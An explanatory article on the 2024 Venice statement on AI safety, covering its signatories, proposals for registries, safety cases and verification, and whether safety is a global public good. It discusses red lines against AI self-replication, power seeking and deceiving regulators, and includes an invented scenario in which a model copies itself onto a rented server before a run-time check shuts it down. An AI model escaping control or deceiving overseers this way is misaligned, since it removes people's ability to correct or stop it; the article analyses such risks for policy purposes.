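# The 2024 Venice statement on AI safety as a global public good

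## The Venice meeting, its signatories and its timing

The "Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good", or Venice statement, is a short policy text on the dangers of advanced AI. A group of scientists and policy experts, most of them from China and Western countries, agreed on it in September 2024 at the third meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series that began in 2023. They argued that the worst risks from AI cross borders, so states should treat AI safety as a global public good, which benefits every country and from which none can be excluded. They asked states for emergency preparedness agreements, a framework for assuring the safety of the most capable models, and independent research on safety and verification.

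The signatories named two routes to catastrophe, "loss of human control" and malicious use, but did not define either. Loss of human control usually means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they can no longer correct it or shut it down. A terrorist getting help with a weapon from a chatbot is an example of malicious use, while a system that copies itself onto computers its developers cannot reach is out of their control even if nobody meant any harm. A later international report on AI safety, summarised by IISD, makes much the same distinction, classing possible loss of control as a malfunction and treating malicious use separately.

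An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks. Such institutes were less than a year old when the group met in Venice.

### Who convened the dialogues and who paid

Four computer scientists started the series: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a Tsinghua professor and former president of the Chinese search company Baidu. Bengio and Yao both hold the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Diplomats would call the format "track II", meaning that people from rival countries talk without representing their governments. IAPS, a US think tank, makes this comparison for meetings of this kind in *International AI safety dialogues*, its guide for organisers.

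The Safe AI Forum, founded by Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, ran the Venice meeting. The forum was then a project inside FAR.AI, a US research non-profit. FAR.AI announced the forum's independence in May 2025 in *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). The Berggruen Institute, a think tank, co-hosted the meeting and provided the venue.

It is unclear who funded the Venice meeting. Good Ventures records that the funder Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totalling $1,167,513 to the forum for its work on AI policy, but gives no dates, so the grants may or may not have paid for Venice. Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists later support specifically for the dialogues, with $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. The forum says it takes no funding from corporate AI labs.

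### Ditchley Park and Beijing

The first dialogue took place in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. Its 19 signatories released their statement on 31 October, the day before the British government's AI summit opened. The text, which the Berkeley research group CHAI published in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), already called AI safety "a global public good", eleven months before the Venice statement took its title from the phrase. The Chinese wording changed from *quanqiu de gongtong liyi*, roughly "the common interest of the world", in the Ditchley version to the economists' term, *quanqiu gonggong chanpin*, in the Venice version.

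Much of the later programme already appears in the Ditchley text. The group wanted compulsory registration of models above a capability threshold, outside audits of developers, and the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed certain red lines. It also asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

It did not say what the red lines should be. That was the work of the second dialogue, at the Aman Summer Palace in Beijing on 10–11 March 2024, with the Beijing Academy of AI as co-host. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out five, and describes the list as open to additions:

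- **Autonomous replication or improvement.** No system should be able to make copies of itself, or make itself more capable, unless humans explicitly approve and help. Building a new system of similar or greater ability counts.
- **Power seeking.** No system should act to increase its power and influence unduly.
- **Assisting weapon development.** No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
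- **Cyberattacks.** No system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- **Deception.** No system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about how likely or how able it is to cross the other four lines.

The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception forbid a system from being able to do these things, while the one on power seeking forbids only the conduct. The words "unduly" and "substantially" also leave much to the judgement of whoever does the measuring. The Beijing group knew this, and asked for methods to turn the lines into tests before any model came near them. On the second day the scientists presented the list to senior Chinese officials and company heads. FAR.AI wrote in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) that the officials "expressed enthusiasm".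 This is the organisers' account of a private meeting, and it doesn't name any of the officials.

### The meeting in Venice

Six months later, the group met in Venice to work out how to stop developers from breaching the Beijing red lines, according to FAR.AI's press release, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). FAR.AI dates the meeting to 6–8 September, whereas the IDAIS website gives 5–8 September but describes a three-day event. An arrival evening on the 5th would explain the difference, but neither source mentions one.

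On the first day the scientists discussed early-warning thresholds, AI safety institutes, verification and international governance, and drafted the statement from those discussions. Policymakers joined on the second day, and the scientists presented the text to them. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2024), an account in Chinese from the institute that Zhang heads, names three of these guests: Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs the European committee on AI standards. All three are listed as signatories, so the list includes both people who drafted the text and people who, by the organisers' account, first saw it when it was presented to them.

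Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer and a third Turing Award winner, took part remotely, according to Tobin's (2024) New York Times article, *A.I. Pioneers Call for Protections Against ‘Catastrophic Risks’*. Three of the best-connected people on the Chinese side, Fu Ying, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, also joined remotely, according to Tsinghua AIR.

### Who signed

IDAIS lists 31 signatories. Sorted by the main post of each, with the organisers' own people apart, they divide as follows.

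| Main post in | Number | Signatories |
|---|---|---|
| China | 11 | Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Fu Ying, Tang Jie, He Tianxing (Tsinghua); Yang Yaodong (Peking University); Zhang HongJiang, Wang Zhongyuan (Beijing Academy of AI); Lu Chaochao, Yang Chao (Shanghai AI Laboratory); Zeng Yi (Chinese Academy of Sciences) |
| United States | 4 | Stuart Russell (Berkeley); Gillian Hadfield (Johns Hopkins); Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar (Carnegie Endowment); Sam Bowman (Anthropic) |
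| Europe | 4 | Robert Trager (Oxford); Mary Robinson (Trinity College Dublin); Sebastian Hallensleben (VDE, a German engineering association); Xin Chen (ETH Zurich) |
| Canada | 3 | Yoshua Bengio, Benjamin Prud'homme (Mila, an AI institute in Montreal); Geoffrey Hinton (Toronto) |
| Singapore | 2 | Ong Chen Hui (Infocomm Media Development Authority); Kwok-Yan Lam (Singapore's AI Safety Institute) |
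| The organisers | 6 | Fynn Heide, Conor McGurk, Saad Siddiqui, Isabella Duan (Safe AI Forum); Adam Gleave (FAR.AI); Dawn Nakagawa (Berggruen Institute) |
| No post listed | 1 | Dan Baer |

Another list from the organisers marks 33 people as Venice signatories, adding Ya-Qin Zhang and Dawn Song, a Berkeley computer scientist. The full reprint of the official text by Zhang's institute carries no names, so it does not settle which list is right. The count of 31 looks safer, because the longer list also marks McGurk as a signatory at Ditchley Park and Beijing, and his name is on neither statement. It is quite possible that the shorter list omits Zhang by mistake, since he convened the meeting, posed for its group photograph and gave a quotation for the press release. Song signed both earlier statements, but none of the accounts of the meeting places her in Venice.

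Excluding the organisers, there were 25 signatories, 11 of them from Chinese institutions. As Tobin noted, some of those institutions receive state funding and advise the government. This makes their signatures more interesting than those of ordinary academics, but also harder to interpret. Fu Ying is a former diplomat and foreign ministry official, but nobody on the list held a post in the central government of China or the United States at the time. Singapore came closest to official participation, with a senior official of its digital regulator and the head of its safety institute.

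Two signatories worked for developers of large AI models: Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, and Tang Jie, chief scientist of the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Bowman was the first employee of a leading Western developer to sign any of the three statements. IDAIS lists nobody from OpenAI, Google or Meta. Chinese industry had more signatories at Beijing, where the chief executives of Zhipu and RealAI and the head of research at ByteDance all signed.

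It is unclear whether the signatories signed for themselves or for their employers. Open letters often include a note that affiliations are for identification only, but neither the statement nor the list of signatories has one. Given the unofficial format, they probably signed in a personal capacity, and nothing indicates that Anthropic or the government of Singapore endorsed the text. The listed job titles may also differ from those at the time of the meeting. IDAIS describes Hinton as a Nobel laureate, but he won the prize in October 2024, a month after the meeting, so the organisers have updated at least some entries since.

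### Publication and press coverage

FAR.AI's release, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, is dated 15 September. The New York Times article followed on Monday the 16th, according to the listing on Hadfield's website (Hadfield 2024). In Tobin's report, Hadfield described the gap that the group wanted to fill by asking "who are you going to call?" if a model began to improve itself on its own. Tobin also quoted an outsider, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who said that Washington and Beijing each feared that slowing down for safety would let the other "zoom ahead".

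Other coverage was less accurate. *AI could soon be beyond our control* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024), a Fortune article, incorrectly reported that the signatories had praised the talks on AI risk that American and Chinese officials held in Geneva that May. The statement never mentions Geneva. The article also said that governments should see AI as a global public good, but the statement's claim is about AI *safety*.

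*AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels's article in the Berggruen Institute's magazine Noema, includes a version of the statement in which new research funds would grow to a third of spending on AI research and development. The final text has only "a significant fraction". Both earlier statements had asked for a third, so Noema probably printed a late draft, and someone in the group was probably unwilling to sign the number again.

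### The diplomatic calendar

The statement came out in a busy stretch for AI diplomacy.

| Date | Event | In the Venice text? |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | Yes, though not by name |
| 21–22 May 2024 | AI summit, Seoul | Yes, though not by name |
| 5 September 2024 | Council of Europe convention on AI opens for signature | No |
| 5–8 September 2024 | Venice dialogue | |
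| 15–16 September 2024 | Publication of the Venice statement | |
| About 19 September 2024 | Final report of the UN advisory body on AI | No |
| 22–23 September 2024 | UN Summit of the Future, with the Global Digital Compact | No |
| 22 or 26 September 2024 | Manhattan Declaration | No |
| November 2024 | First meeting of the network of AI safety institutes | No |
| 10–11 February 2025 | AI Action Summit, Paris | No |

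ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives the dates of the first two summits. At Bletchley, 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration on AI risk, according to China Daily. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) refers to "two intergovernmental summits" and credits them with creating the safety institutes. It asks states to fund those institutes properly and to keep holding summits. Its only other reference to diplomacy is a general request to support "other global governance efforts".

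The Council of Europe's convention, a treaty on AI, human rights and democracy, opened for signature on the day participants were arriving in Venice. The United Kingdom, the United States and the EU were among the first to sign, according to Stephenson Harwood's *The Neural Network* (2024).

Two weeks later, at the Summit of the Future in New York, UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, which included plans for a scientific panel and a regular intergovernmental dialogue on AI. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, announced a Chinese project on AI capacity building in a speech there on 23 September, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* reported.

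Readers most easily confuse the Venice statement with the Manhattan Declaration, which Bengio and Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study sponsored and 21 experts signed. GZERO Media's *Global researchers sign new pact to make AI a “global public good”* (2024) uses nearly the same phrase as the Venice statement, but applies it to AI itself rather than to AI safety. GZERO Media dates the signing to 26 September, while Mila, Bengio's institute, dates it to 22 September, after a meeting at UN headquarters.

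The evidence that the organisers timed the Venice statement to coincide with UN events is circumstantial. The statement was published a week before the UN's busiest fortnight, which would have been a sensible choice. Bengio and Prud'homme signed both texts, and Zeng Yi sat on the UN advisory body. Neither FAR.AI's release nor Tobin's report mentions a UN event, and Tsinghua AIR says only that the statement would go to policymakers in several countries.

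The evidence that the Venice statement was later used at these meetings is no stronger. In the release, Zhang said many governments, including China's, had drawn on the dialogues' statements when making policy. He gave no example, and since he was speaking as the Venice statement came out, he must have meant the two earlier ones.

Later events partly matched what the signatories wanted. In November 2024 the United States hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which Tsinghua CISS's *人工智能安全研究所国际网络会议前瞻* (2024) previewed for Chinese readers. The network's members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not a member. It had no national institute to send, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* noted in its review of the year, although the city governments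 of Shanghai and Beijing had set up similar labs in July and September.

The signatories changed at the Paris summit in February 2025, where China and more than 60 others signed the final statement but the United States and the United Kingdom declined. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* describes the statement as mainly a case for developing AI.

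## What the statement asks states to do

The signatories begin by predicting that AI systems that match or surpass human intelligence will probably arrive within decades, and they write that many experts expect them much sooner. If people lose control of such a system, or somebody uses one maliciously, the harm could reach all of humanity. A country with strict rules could still suffer from a mistake made under laxer rules abroad, so no state can deal with the risk alone.

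Scientists do not yet know how to control advanced AI systems. The signatories want research on this to start quickly because it has to be finished before the systems arrive. They ask states to prepare for these systems "regardless of their development timescale", so their case does not depend on predicting the date correctly. They do not say so, but their best argument is probably that it is better for a government to waste some money by preparing ten years too early than to prepare a year too late and perhaps not get a second chance.

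In the text that IDAIS published, the signatories ask for AI safety to be kept separate from the competition between China and the United States over what AI can do, as "a cooperative area of academic and technical activity". They do not ask the two countries to stop competing. They give two reasons to think this is possible: governments had already agreed on principles at two summits, and states have made agreements with rivals in the past when everyone trusted the means of checking them, though the signatories name no example of such an agreement. Gardels compared the dialogues to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from East and West discussed nuclear weapons, and which he credits with influencing treaties such as the Partial Test Ban Treaty.

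Six of the signatories, including Hinton, Yao, Xue and Hadfield, had already raised these worries as co-authors of *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which the journal Science published in May 2024. The Venice statement added a more detailed list of actions for governments.

### Emergency preparedness

Each state would first set up an authority able to detect and respond to AI incidents within its borders. These authorities would then jointly write a global contingency plan. An international body would bring them together and see that every state adopted a minimum set of measures, namely model registration, disclosure and tripwires.

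The signatories do not describe a register, but two of them had worked on a detailed design published in the same month as the Venice statement. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposed national databases of the most capable models. Hadfield was one of its four authors, and Cuéllar collaborated on it. Developers would register a model before releasing it and revisit the entry twice a year. An entry would cover the model's size, the computing power and data used in training, the security around it, and the results of any safety tests. A developer that failed to register would pay a percentage of its annual turnover, and other businesses would have to check that any such model they used was on the register. Registration would not be a licence, because the government could not refuse to register a model on the grounds that it was dangerous.

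Developers can avoid a national register by moving to another country. Trager, another signatory, had argued in Seoul in May 2024 for international reporting by developers and by the companies that supply computing power. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Importance of AI international reporting regimes highlighted at key summits* (2024), he said this "would enable detection of attempts to avoid domestic regulation".

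The signatories use the word "tripwires" twice without defining it. A tripwire usually means a condition agreed in advance that triggers a set response. The official Chinese translation, which Tsinghua AIR reprinted, renders the word once as *yujing chufadian*, "early-warning trigger points", and once as "early-warning mechanisms". The Chinese for the early-warning thresholds in the second proposal also begins with *yujing*, so a Chinese reader could easily take tripwires and thresholds for the same thing. In English the two look separate, and neither version explains how they relate.

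Over time the international body could also set standards for checking whether states enforce their own rules. States "can" penalize those that fail to comply, for example by denying them access to their markets. The Beijing statement from six months earlier was firmer. In IDAIS's text of it, access to global markets "should be conditioned" on a country's rules meeting global standards, as determined by an international audit.

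In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) had already proposed a more specific version of the idea than the Venice statement contains. An International AI Organization would certify whole jurisdictions rather than individual firms, and member states could ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified jurisdictions. Such a ban would hurt an uncertified country far more than a ban on its AI products alone, since it might also cover the country's cars and clothes.

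### Safety assurance

The second proposal would require developers to show their national authority that none of their systems, released or in development, will cross red lines like the Beijing ones. How much they have to show would depend on early-warning thresholds, the levels of capability at which a model may cross a red line or come close to it. The signatories present this as a way to harmonise AI companies' "responsible scaling policies", which are voluntary promises to add safeguards as models become more capable.

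Models below the thresholds need only limited testing. Testing gives only a rough picture of a model, so for models above the thresholds the signatories want a high-confidence safety case, which they define as "a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community" that the system's design is safe. For sufficiently advanced systems, the safety case should also cover the company itself, including its incentives and who is accountable for what.

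The definition of a safety case seems to have changed late. In the apparent draft that Gardels printed, a safety case had to show "a low probability of harm in a transparent, explainable manner". The final wording adds a requirement for numbers, but the test is now whether scientists find the analysis convincing, rather than how likely the system is to do harm. The Chinese translation blurs the idea further. It uses three different terms for a safety case, mostly *anquan baogao*, "safety report", which doesn't imply that the document must persuade anyone.

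The statement asks states to require developers to test regularly for dangerous capabilities. Independent auditors would examine each developer before release, with enough access to its staff, systems and records to check its claims. States could also bar further training or deployment until experts approve the developer's safety case.

Safety checks would continue after a model is released, because models may interact with each other and with users in ways that nobody predicted. The signatories suggest continuous automated assessment of a model's behaviour, central databases of incidents, and reports on where critical systems have come to rely on AI. They also want automated run-time checks, which test whether the assumptions in the safety case still hold while the model is running and shut it down safely if somebody uses it outside the setting it was approved for.

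Engineers could also have a personal duty to protect the public, as doctors and lawyers do, which might give them grounds to refuse an employer's unsafe order. Since countries will write different rules, they should make those rules comparable and recognise each other's, so that developers don't have to start compliance again in every market.

### Research and verification

The third proposal is for a series of Global AI Safety and Verification Funds, which would grow to "a significant fraction" of world spending on AI research and development. That is vaguer than the one-third share the two earlier groups had wanted. The Venice funds would also pay for independent research, whereas developers could have met the Ditchley Park request entirely in-house, since it concerned their own budgets. The Ditchley Park statement asked only governments to fund academic and non-profit work (IDAIS, 2023).

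The statement is less clear about who would fund the research. Its opening summary mentions governments and philanthropists, and explains that a wide range of funders would keep the research independent. The detailed section also includes corporations among those who should enable the research. The two passages are hard to reconcile if independence means independence from the companies whose claims the researchers would check.

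Besides basic safety research, the funds would pay for work on ways for a state to check a developer's test results and whether the safeguards in its safety case are in place. States might later use the same methods on each other. The signatories list three kinds: in-person inspections by independent auditors, software that keeps an audit trail of what a developer did and when, and mechanisms built into AI chips that could, for example, record how much computing went into a training run. All three should protect secrets, since no company or government will hand over its best model for inspection. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong, of Tsinghua, also calls for independent checks that do not expose a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

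The signatories expect these methods to serve both domestic regulators and international agreements, which may be optimistic. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a study of checks built into chips, the needs of a domestic regulator differ substantially from those of a body that verifies a treaty. A regulator can send inspectors to a company and fine it for false records, but a treaty body may be dealing with a government that controls the building, the power supply and the inspectors' visas.

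### An invented model, from registration to incident

Suppose a company in Country A trains a model called Heron and plans to sell it there and in Country B. The example and all its numbers are invented.

Country A requires registration of every model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. Training Heron took three times that many, so the company registers it and discloses the model's size, training data and test results to the national authority.

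The company then tests Heron for the abilities that the red lines forbid. For self-copying, the safety authorities have agreed on 50 tasks a model would need to master before it could install itself on outside computers, and have set the early-warning threshold at 10 tasks. A model that managed six would need little further testing, but Heron manages 14, so the company must write a safety case.

In 300,000 test runs, Heron has never tried to copy itself. By a standard rule of thumb, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3 in 300,000, or 1 in 100,000. But customers will give Heron 100 million tasks a year, so it could still make as many as 1,000 attempts a year. If a monitoring program misses one attempt in 1,000, one copy a year could get out. This estimate holds only if Heron behaves the same way at work as it does in tests. More testing would help only slowly, so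 the company is changing the design to run Heron only on machines with no route to outside servers. Its safety case now rests mainly on that change.

Independent auditors inspect the machines and the test records. Country A has chosen to require approval as well, so a panel of outside experts reads the safety case and accepts it. Country B recognises Country A's framework and lets Heron in without repeating the work.

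Eight months later, a customer in Country B connects Heron to another company's AI agent, which holds the passwords to a cloud service. Heron now has a route to outside servers, so it rents one and starts to copy itself. A run-time check detects that the safety case's main assumption no longer holds and shuts Heron down, but the copy on the rented server is already running.

The developer reports the incident to Country A's authority, which alerts its counterpart in Country B. Having these authorities in place would answer Hadfield's question about whom to call. Under a tripwire they had already agreed on, once a copy is confirmed outside the developer's control, every member must suspend the model within 24 hours and warn its cloud companies. Country B's authority orders the cloud company to switch off the server, and the international body passes what it has learned to everyone else.

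If Country B had no authority, or stayed outside the agreement, Country A could do little about the copy. The other states could threaten to close their markets to Country B, but such a threat takes months to work, and the copy might need only hours.

### "Must", "should" and "could"

Much of Heron's story depends on choices that the signatories leave to each state. Their verbs are uneven, as the main measures show.

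| Measure | Who acts | Verb in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Set up an authority to detect and respond to incidents | States | should |
| Adopt registration, disclosure and tripwires | States, with the international body making sure of it | would |
| Set early-warning thresholds | "We" | should |
| Show that systems will not cross red lines | Developers | must |
| Submit a safety case | Developers | should |
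| Require regular tests and independent audits | States | should |
| Make training or deployment depend on experts' approval | States | could |
| Give engineers a professional duty to the public | States | can |
| Run automated checks during use | Nobody named | should |
| Set up incident reporting and contingency plans | Experts and safety authorities | should |
| Tie market access to compliance | Nobody named | can |

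The signatories also use softer language for the three proposals, which they write that the international community "should consider" setting up. They use "must" mostly for things states were already doing, such as funding safety institutes and holding summits, and otherwise for demands as general as going further.

The statement's use of "could" for approval matters most. A state that did everything the signatories say it should would have a register, regular tests, an audit and a safety case on file, but might still have no power to stop a release. An auditor can establish that a company reported its numbers honestly without anyone deciding whether they are good enough. The requirement that a developer "must demonstrate" safety to an authority can fairly be read to mean that the developer fails if the authority is unconvinced, but the signatories do not say what happens next.

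The statement is also unclear about when developers must make their safety case. In the summary, it is before deployment. In the detailed section, developers answer for systems they "develop or deploy", and the optional approval comes before "further training or deployment". The Ditchley Park group was clearer, asking developers of the most advanced models to satisfy regulators both during training and before release. The timing matters for red lines that forbid an ability and not just its use. A model that can copy itself has crossed such a line while still in the laboratory, so a safety case written just before release comes too late to prevent that.

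### What the signatories left open

The signatories do not say who should set the early-warning thresholds. Their "we" could mean scientists, the national authorities or the international body. The fifth dialogue, held in London in April 2026, addressed this for hacking ability. Its statement, reprinted in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), says that governments and developers should set the thresholds jointly, and that a "legal compact" should require testing and delayed release based on those thresholds. Dong argues that verification cannot take the politics out of AI entirely, and counts the placing of red lines among the matters that remain political.

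The signatories also give no number for "high confidence". In the invented case, one escaped copy a year was clearly too many, but they don't indicate whether the limit should be one every hundred years or one every million years. Nor do they specify how many scientists must be convinced before the scientific community counts as convinced, which is a problem because the field's leading figures disagree about whether the danger exists.

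The size of the funds is equally unclear. If the world spent a hypothetical $200 billion a year on AI research and development, 5% would be $10 billion and a third would be about $67 billion. Either amount might count as a significant fraction.

The international body would consist of national safety authorities, but the statement does not specify its member countries, voting rule, budget or any link to the United Nations. The signatories do not say whether China and the United States must both join before the body can start work. China did not yet have a national safety institute, so it would have had to create or choose an authority to represent it. The body is supposed to ensure that states adopt the minimum measures, but at first it would have no way to compel them.

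### What can wait

The signatories' most ambitious request is for states to build an international regime that prevents the development of models that could pose global catastrophic risks. It is their only request to stop dangerous models from being built anywhere, and they set no deadline for it, asking for it only "in the longer term". The timing of related measures is also loose, with enforcement through standards and markets to come "over time", checks by one state on another "in the future", and comprehensive verification "eventually".

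This order makes sense because a government will not give up a powerful model on a rival's word. A ban therefore needs trusted verification, verification needs research, and somebody in each country has to be responsible for all of it. But the signatories also believe the catastrophe "could arrive at any time". If it came early, states would have registers, tripwires and a contingency plan, but no way yet to check on each other and no agreement against building the model.

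## Whether AI safety is a global public good, and who disagrees

The signatories call AI safety a global public good in the title and once in the text, but they never define the term. The only reason they give is "the global nature of these risks", which is not quite enough, because protection against a global risk can still be a private good. Heatwaves threaten most countries, for example, but an air conditioner cools only its buyer's house.

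Economists call a good public if it is non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for anyone else, and non-excludable, meaning that nobody can keep others from benefiting. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a March 2025 study by Blomquist, Siegel and 14 colleagues, illustrates this with three examples. Fish in the open ocean are not a public good because they are rival: a caught fish is gone. An academic journal is excludable because its publisher can demand a subscription, which makes it what economists call a club good. A low risk of world war is a public good because it is both non-rival and non-excludable. One of the study's researchers, Trager, had signed the Venice statement.

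### Which parts of AI safety pass the test

| Part of AI safety | Does one user leave less for others? | Can its owner shut others out? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published research | No | No | Public |
| A state's restraint | No | No | Public |
| A company's secret safeguards | No | Yes | Club |
| The protection those safeguards give outsiders | No | Mostly not | Public |
| Specialists and computing power | Yes | Yes | Private |

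Once a method for detecting deception by AI models during testing is published, every laboratory can use it. A government that stops a company from building a system that might escape human control also makes all other countries safer, and it cannot limit that benefit to its own country.

A company's private safeguards are harder to classify as a public or private good. The company can keep its methods secret, but when the safeguards stop a terrorist from getting help from its model, most of the people they protect are not its customers.

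Blomquist and colleagues also distinguish the goal of safe AI, which they think can be a public good, from the tools for reaching it, which may not be. They think the Venice statement applies the term to the tools, namely safety protocols and verification methods. This is a generous reading, since the signatories never say which parts they mean.

### Free-riding and trust

A public good tends to be underfunded because people can enjoy it without paying. In this invented example, two states each decide whether to spend 10 on AI safety, and every 10 spent gives each state a benefit of 7, whoever pays. The table shows what one state ends up with.

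| | The other state spends 10 | The other state spends nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Spend 10** | 4 | −3 |
| **Spend nothing** | 7 | 0 |

If both states spend, each receives 14, for a net gain of 4. But whatever the other does, each is better off by 3 if it keeps its money, so both keep it and gain nothing. This is the prisoner's dilemma. A penalty of more than 3 for not spending would solve it, and the signatories' idea of tying market access to compliance could provide one. Inspections alone would not, because a state that knows its rival has spent still does better by not spending, but they would help identify whom to penalise.

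Now suppose that safety works only if both states pay. Each receives 14 if both spend 10, and otherwise neither receives anything.

| | The other state spends 10 | The other state spends nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Spend 10** | 4 | −10 |
| **Spend nothing** | 0 | 0 |

A state that trusts its rival to pay has no reason to cheat here, since cheating would leave it 4 worse off. Its only risk is paying alone. If it thinks its rival will pay with probability *p*, paying is worthwhile when 14*p* − 10 is above zero, or *p* is above about 71%. Verification can raise *p* past that point even if there is no penalty for cheating.

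Which table is closer to reality depends on the danger. Blomquist and colleagues distinguish problems where everyone's efforts add up, as in the first table, from "weakest link" problems, where the most careless participant determines how safe everybody is. The second table is a simple weakest-link problem. The signatories' main worry, that a mistake under lax rules in one country could harm all the others, is also a weakest-link problem. This is a good reason for their emphasis on verification. There are also "best shot" problems, where a single breakthrough is enough for everyone. Some safety research is probably a best-shot problem, and one rich country could pay for it.

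But weakest-link cooperation is fragile. If ten states must all comply and each has an independent 95% chance of doing so, each state can be only 63% sure that the other nine will comply, which is below the 71% it needs.

Rivalry can also turn the second problem back into the first. Suppose a state that skips its payment while the other pays gains a technological lead worth 5. It then ends up with 5 by cheating and 4 by cooperating, so trusting the other state to pay is no longer enough to make it cooperate.

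### The limits of the idea

Blomquist and colleagues conclude that some parts of AI safety do have both properties of a public good. This idea gives governments a reason to fund work that companies neglect, since a company pays the full cost of a safety measure but captures only some of the benefit. A powerful state might gain enough to act alone. In the first example, if spending 10 brought the spender 12 instead of 7, it would spend the 10 regardless of what its rival did. The study recommends no particular policy and ends with questions for research.

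It also finds several problems with the idea:

- **Responsibility.** If safety is everybody's job, the few companies and states that create most of the danger may find it easier to avoid blame. This applies less to the Venice statement than to the phrase in general, because the signatories put the burden of proof on developers.
- **Capabilities.** Some safety work also makes models more powerful. Testing protocols, incident reports and shutdown mechanisms are fairly easy to separate from that. Research on making systems more reliable, or on making them pursue the aims their developers intend, is not. Companies can also present ordinary progress as safety work.
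- **Fairness.** Poorer countries may see safety rules as a barrier to their development, as many saw limits on emissions. Climate negotiators responded with "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which countries do not all carry the same burden. The Venice statement contains no such principle.
- **Private investment.** A company may spend less on safety research if everyone expects it to give the results away.

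### AI safety and AI itself

Calling AI safety a public good is different from calling AI itself one, though even people close to the dialogues confuse the two. Gardels, for example, writes of "regulating AI as a global public good" in an article with "AI Safety" in its title.

AI itself largely fails the two tests for a public good. Companies charge for access to their models, and governments restrict the sale of chips. People who call AI a public good are usually making a reasonable political demand that countries share it, rather than describing AI as it is now.

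In UN and Chinese documents, "global public good" often covers knowledge, skills and infrastructure as well as safety. According to Blomquist and colleagues, the UN advisory body applied the term to pooled scientific knowledge, among other things, and proposed a global fund to narrow the gap between countries with AI and those without. A Chinese report, published at a Shanghai conference two months before the Venice meeting, applied it to the ability to govern AI. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a Chinese-led report from the World Internet Conference, is also concerned with access. It calls for all countries to have an equal chance to develop and use AI within a UN-centred system. Zeng Yi, who signed the Venice statement, co-led the work on this report, so some people evidently hold both views.

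Treating AI as a global public good can conflict with treating AI safety as one. A state that takes the first view will expect access to the best models, but the second may mean that nobody gets some of them. Once a developer publishes a model for everyone to download, the developer cannot take it back if somebody later finds a dangerous ability.

### Can rivals keep safety separate?

The signatories want states to cooperate on safety while competing on capabilities. The objection is that safety work is hard to separate from capabilities work. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common safety technique that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, also makes the model perform better. Testing whether a model can help build a biological weapon may require secret information about such weapons. A country that cooperates with a rival on this kind of work could end up strengthening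 the rival.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) is the most useful work on this problem. It examines four kinds of joint work for four dangers: the work might advance AI everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, reveal secrets, or let the rival do damage, such as by hiding a back door in shared software.

They find that rivals can work together more easily on verification methods and shared protocols than on shared infrastructure or tests of models. A method for proving how much computing a company used does little to improve anyone's AI, and a protocol mostly records what both sides already know. Infrastructure is riskier because the same computers and software can serve other purposes.

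Verification has risks too. An inspector in a data centre may learn how its security works, and a state that helps design a checking device could secretly build in a way to cheat it. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying people to find flaws. They also cite precedents, which the Venice statement does not. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. Under the later Open Skies Treaty, countries let others fly over their territory with sensors of an agreed resolution, which limited what the visitors could see.

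This is encouraging for the signatories, since the second example also requires verification. But four of them (Bengio, Trager, Siddiqui and McGurk) co-wrote the paper, which examines the risks of cooperation without trying to measure its benefits.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is the most prominent person to fear both AI and China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that companies must improve their models more slowly, but also that not building AI may leave it to authoritarian powers. He fears that a Chinese lead would put the United States and the rest of the world in grave danger. In the example, this lead is worth 5, but he would put its value much higher. If he is right, a democracy that slows down alone may make the world less safe.

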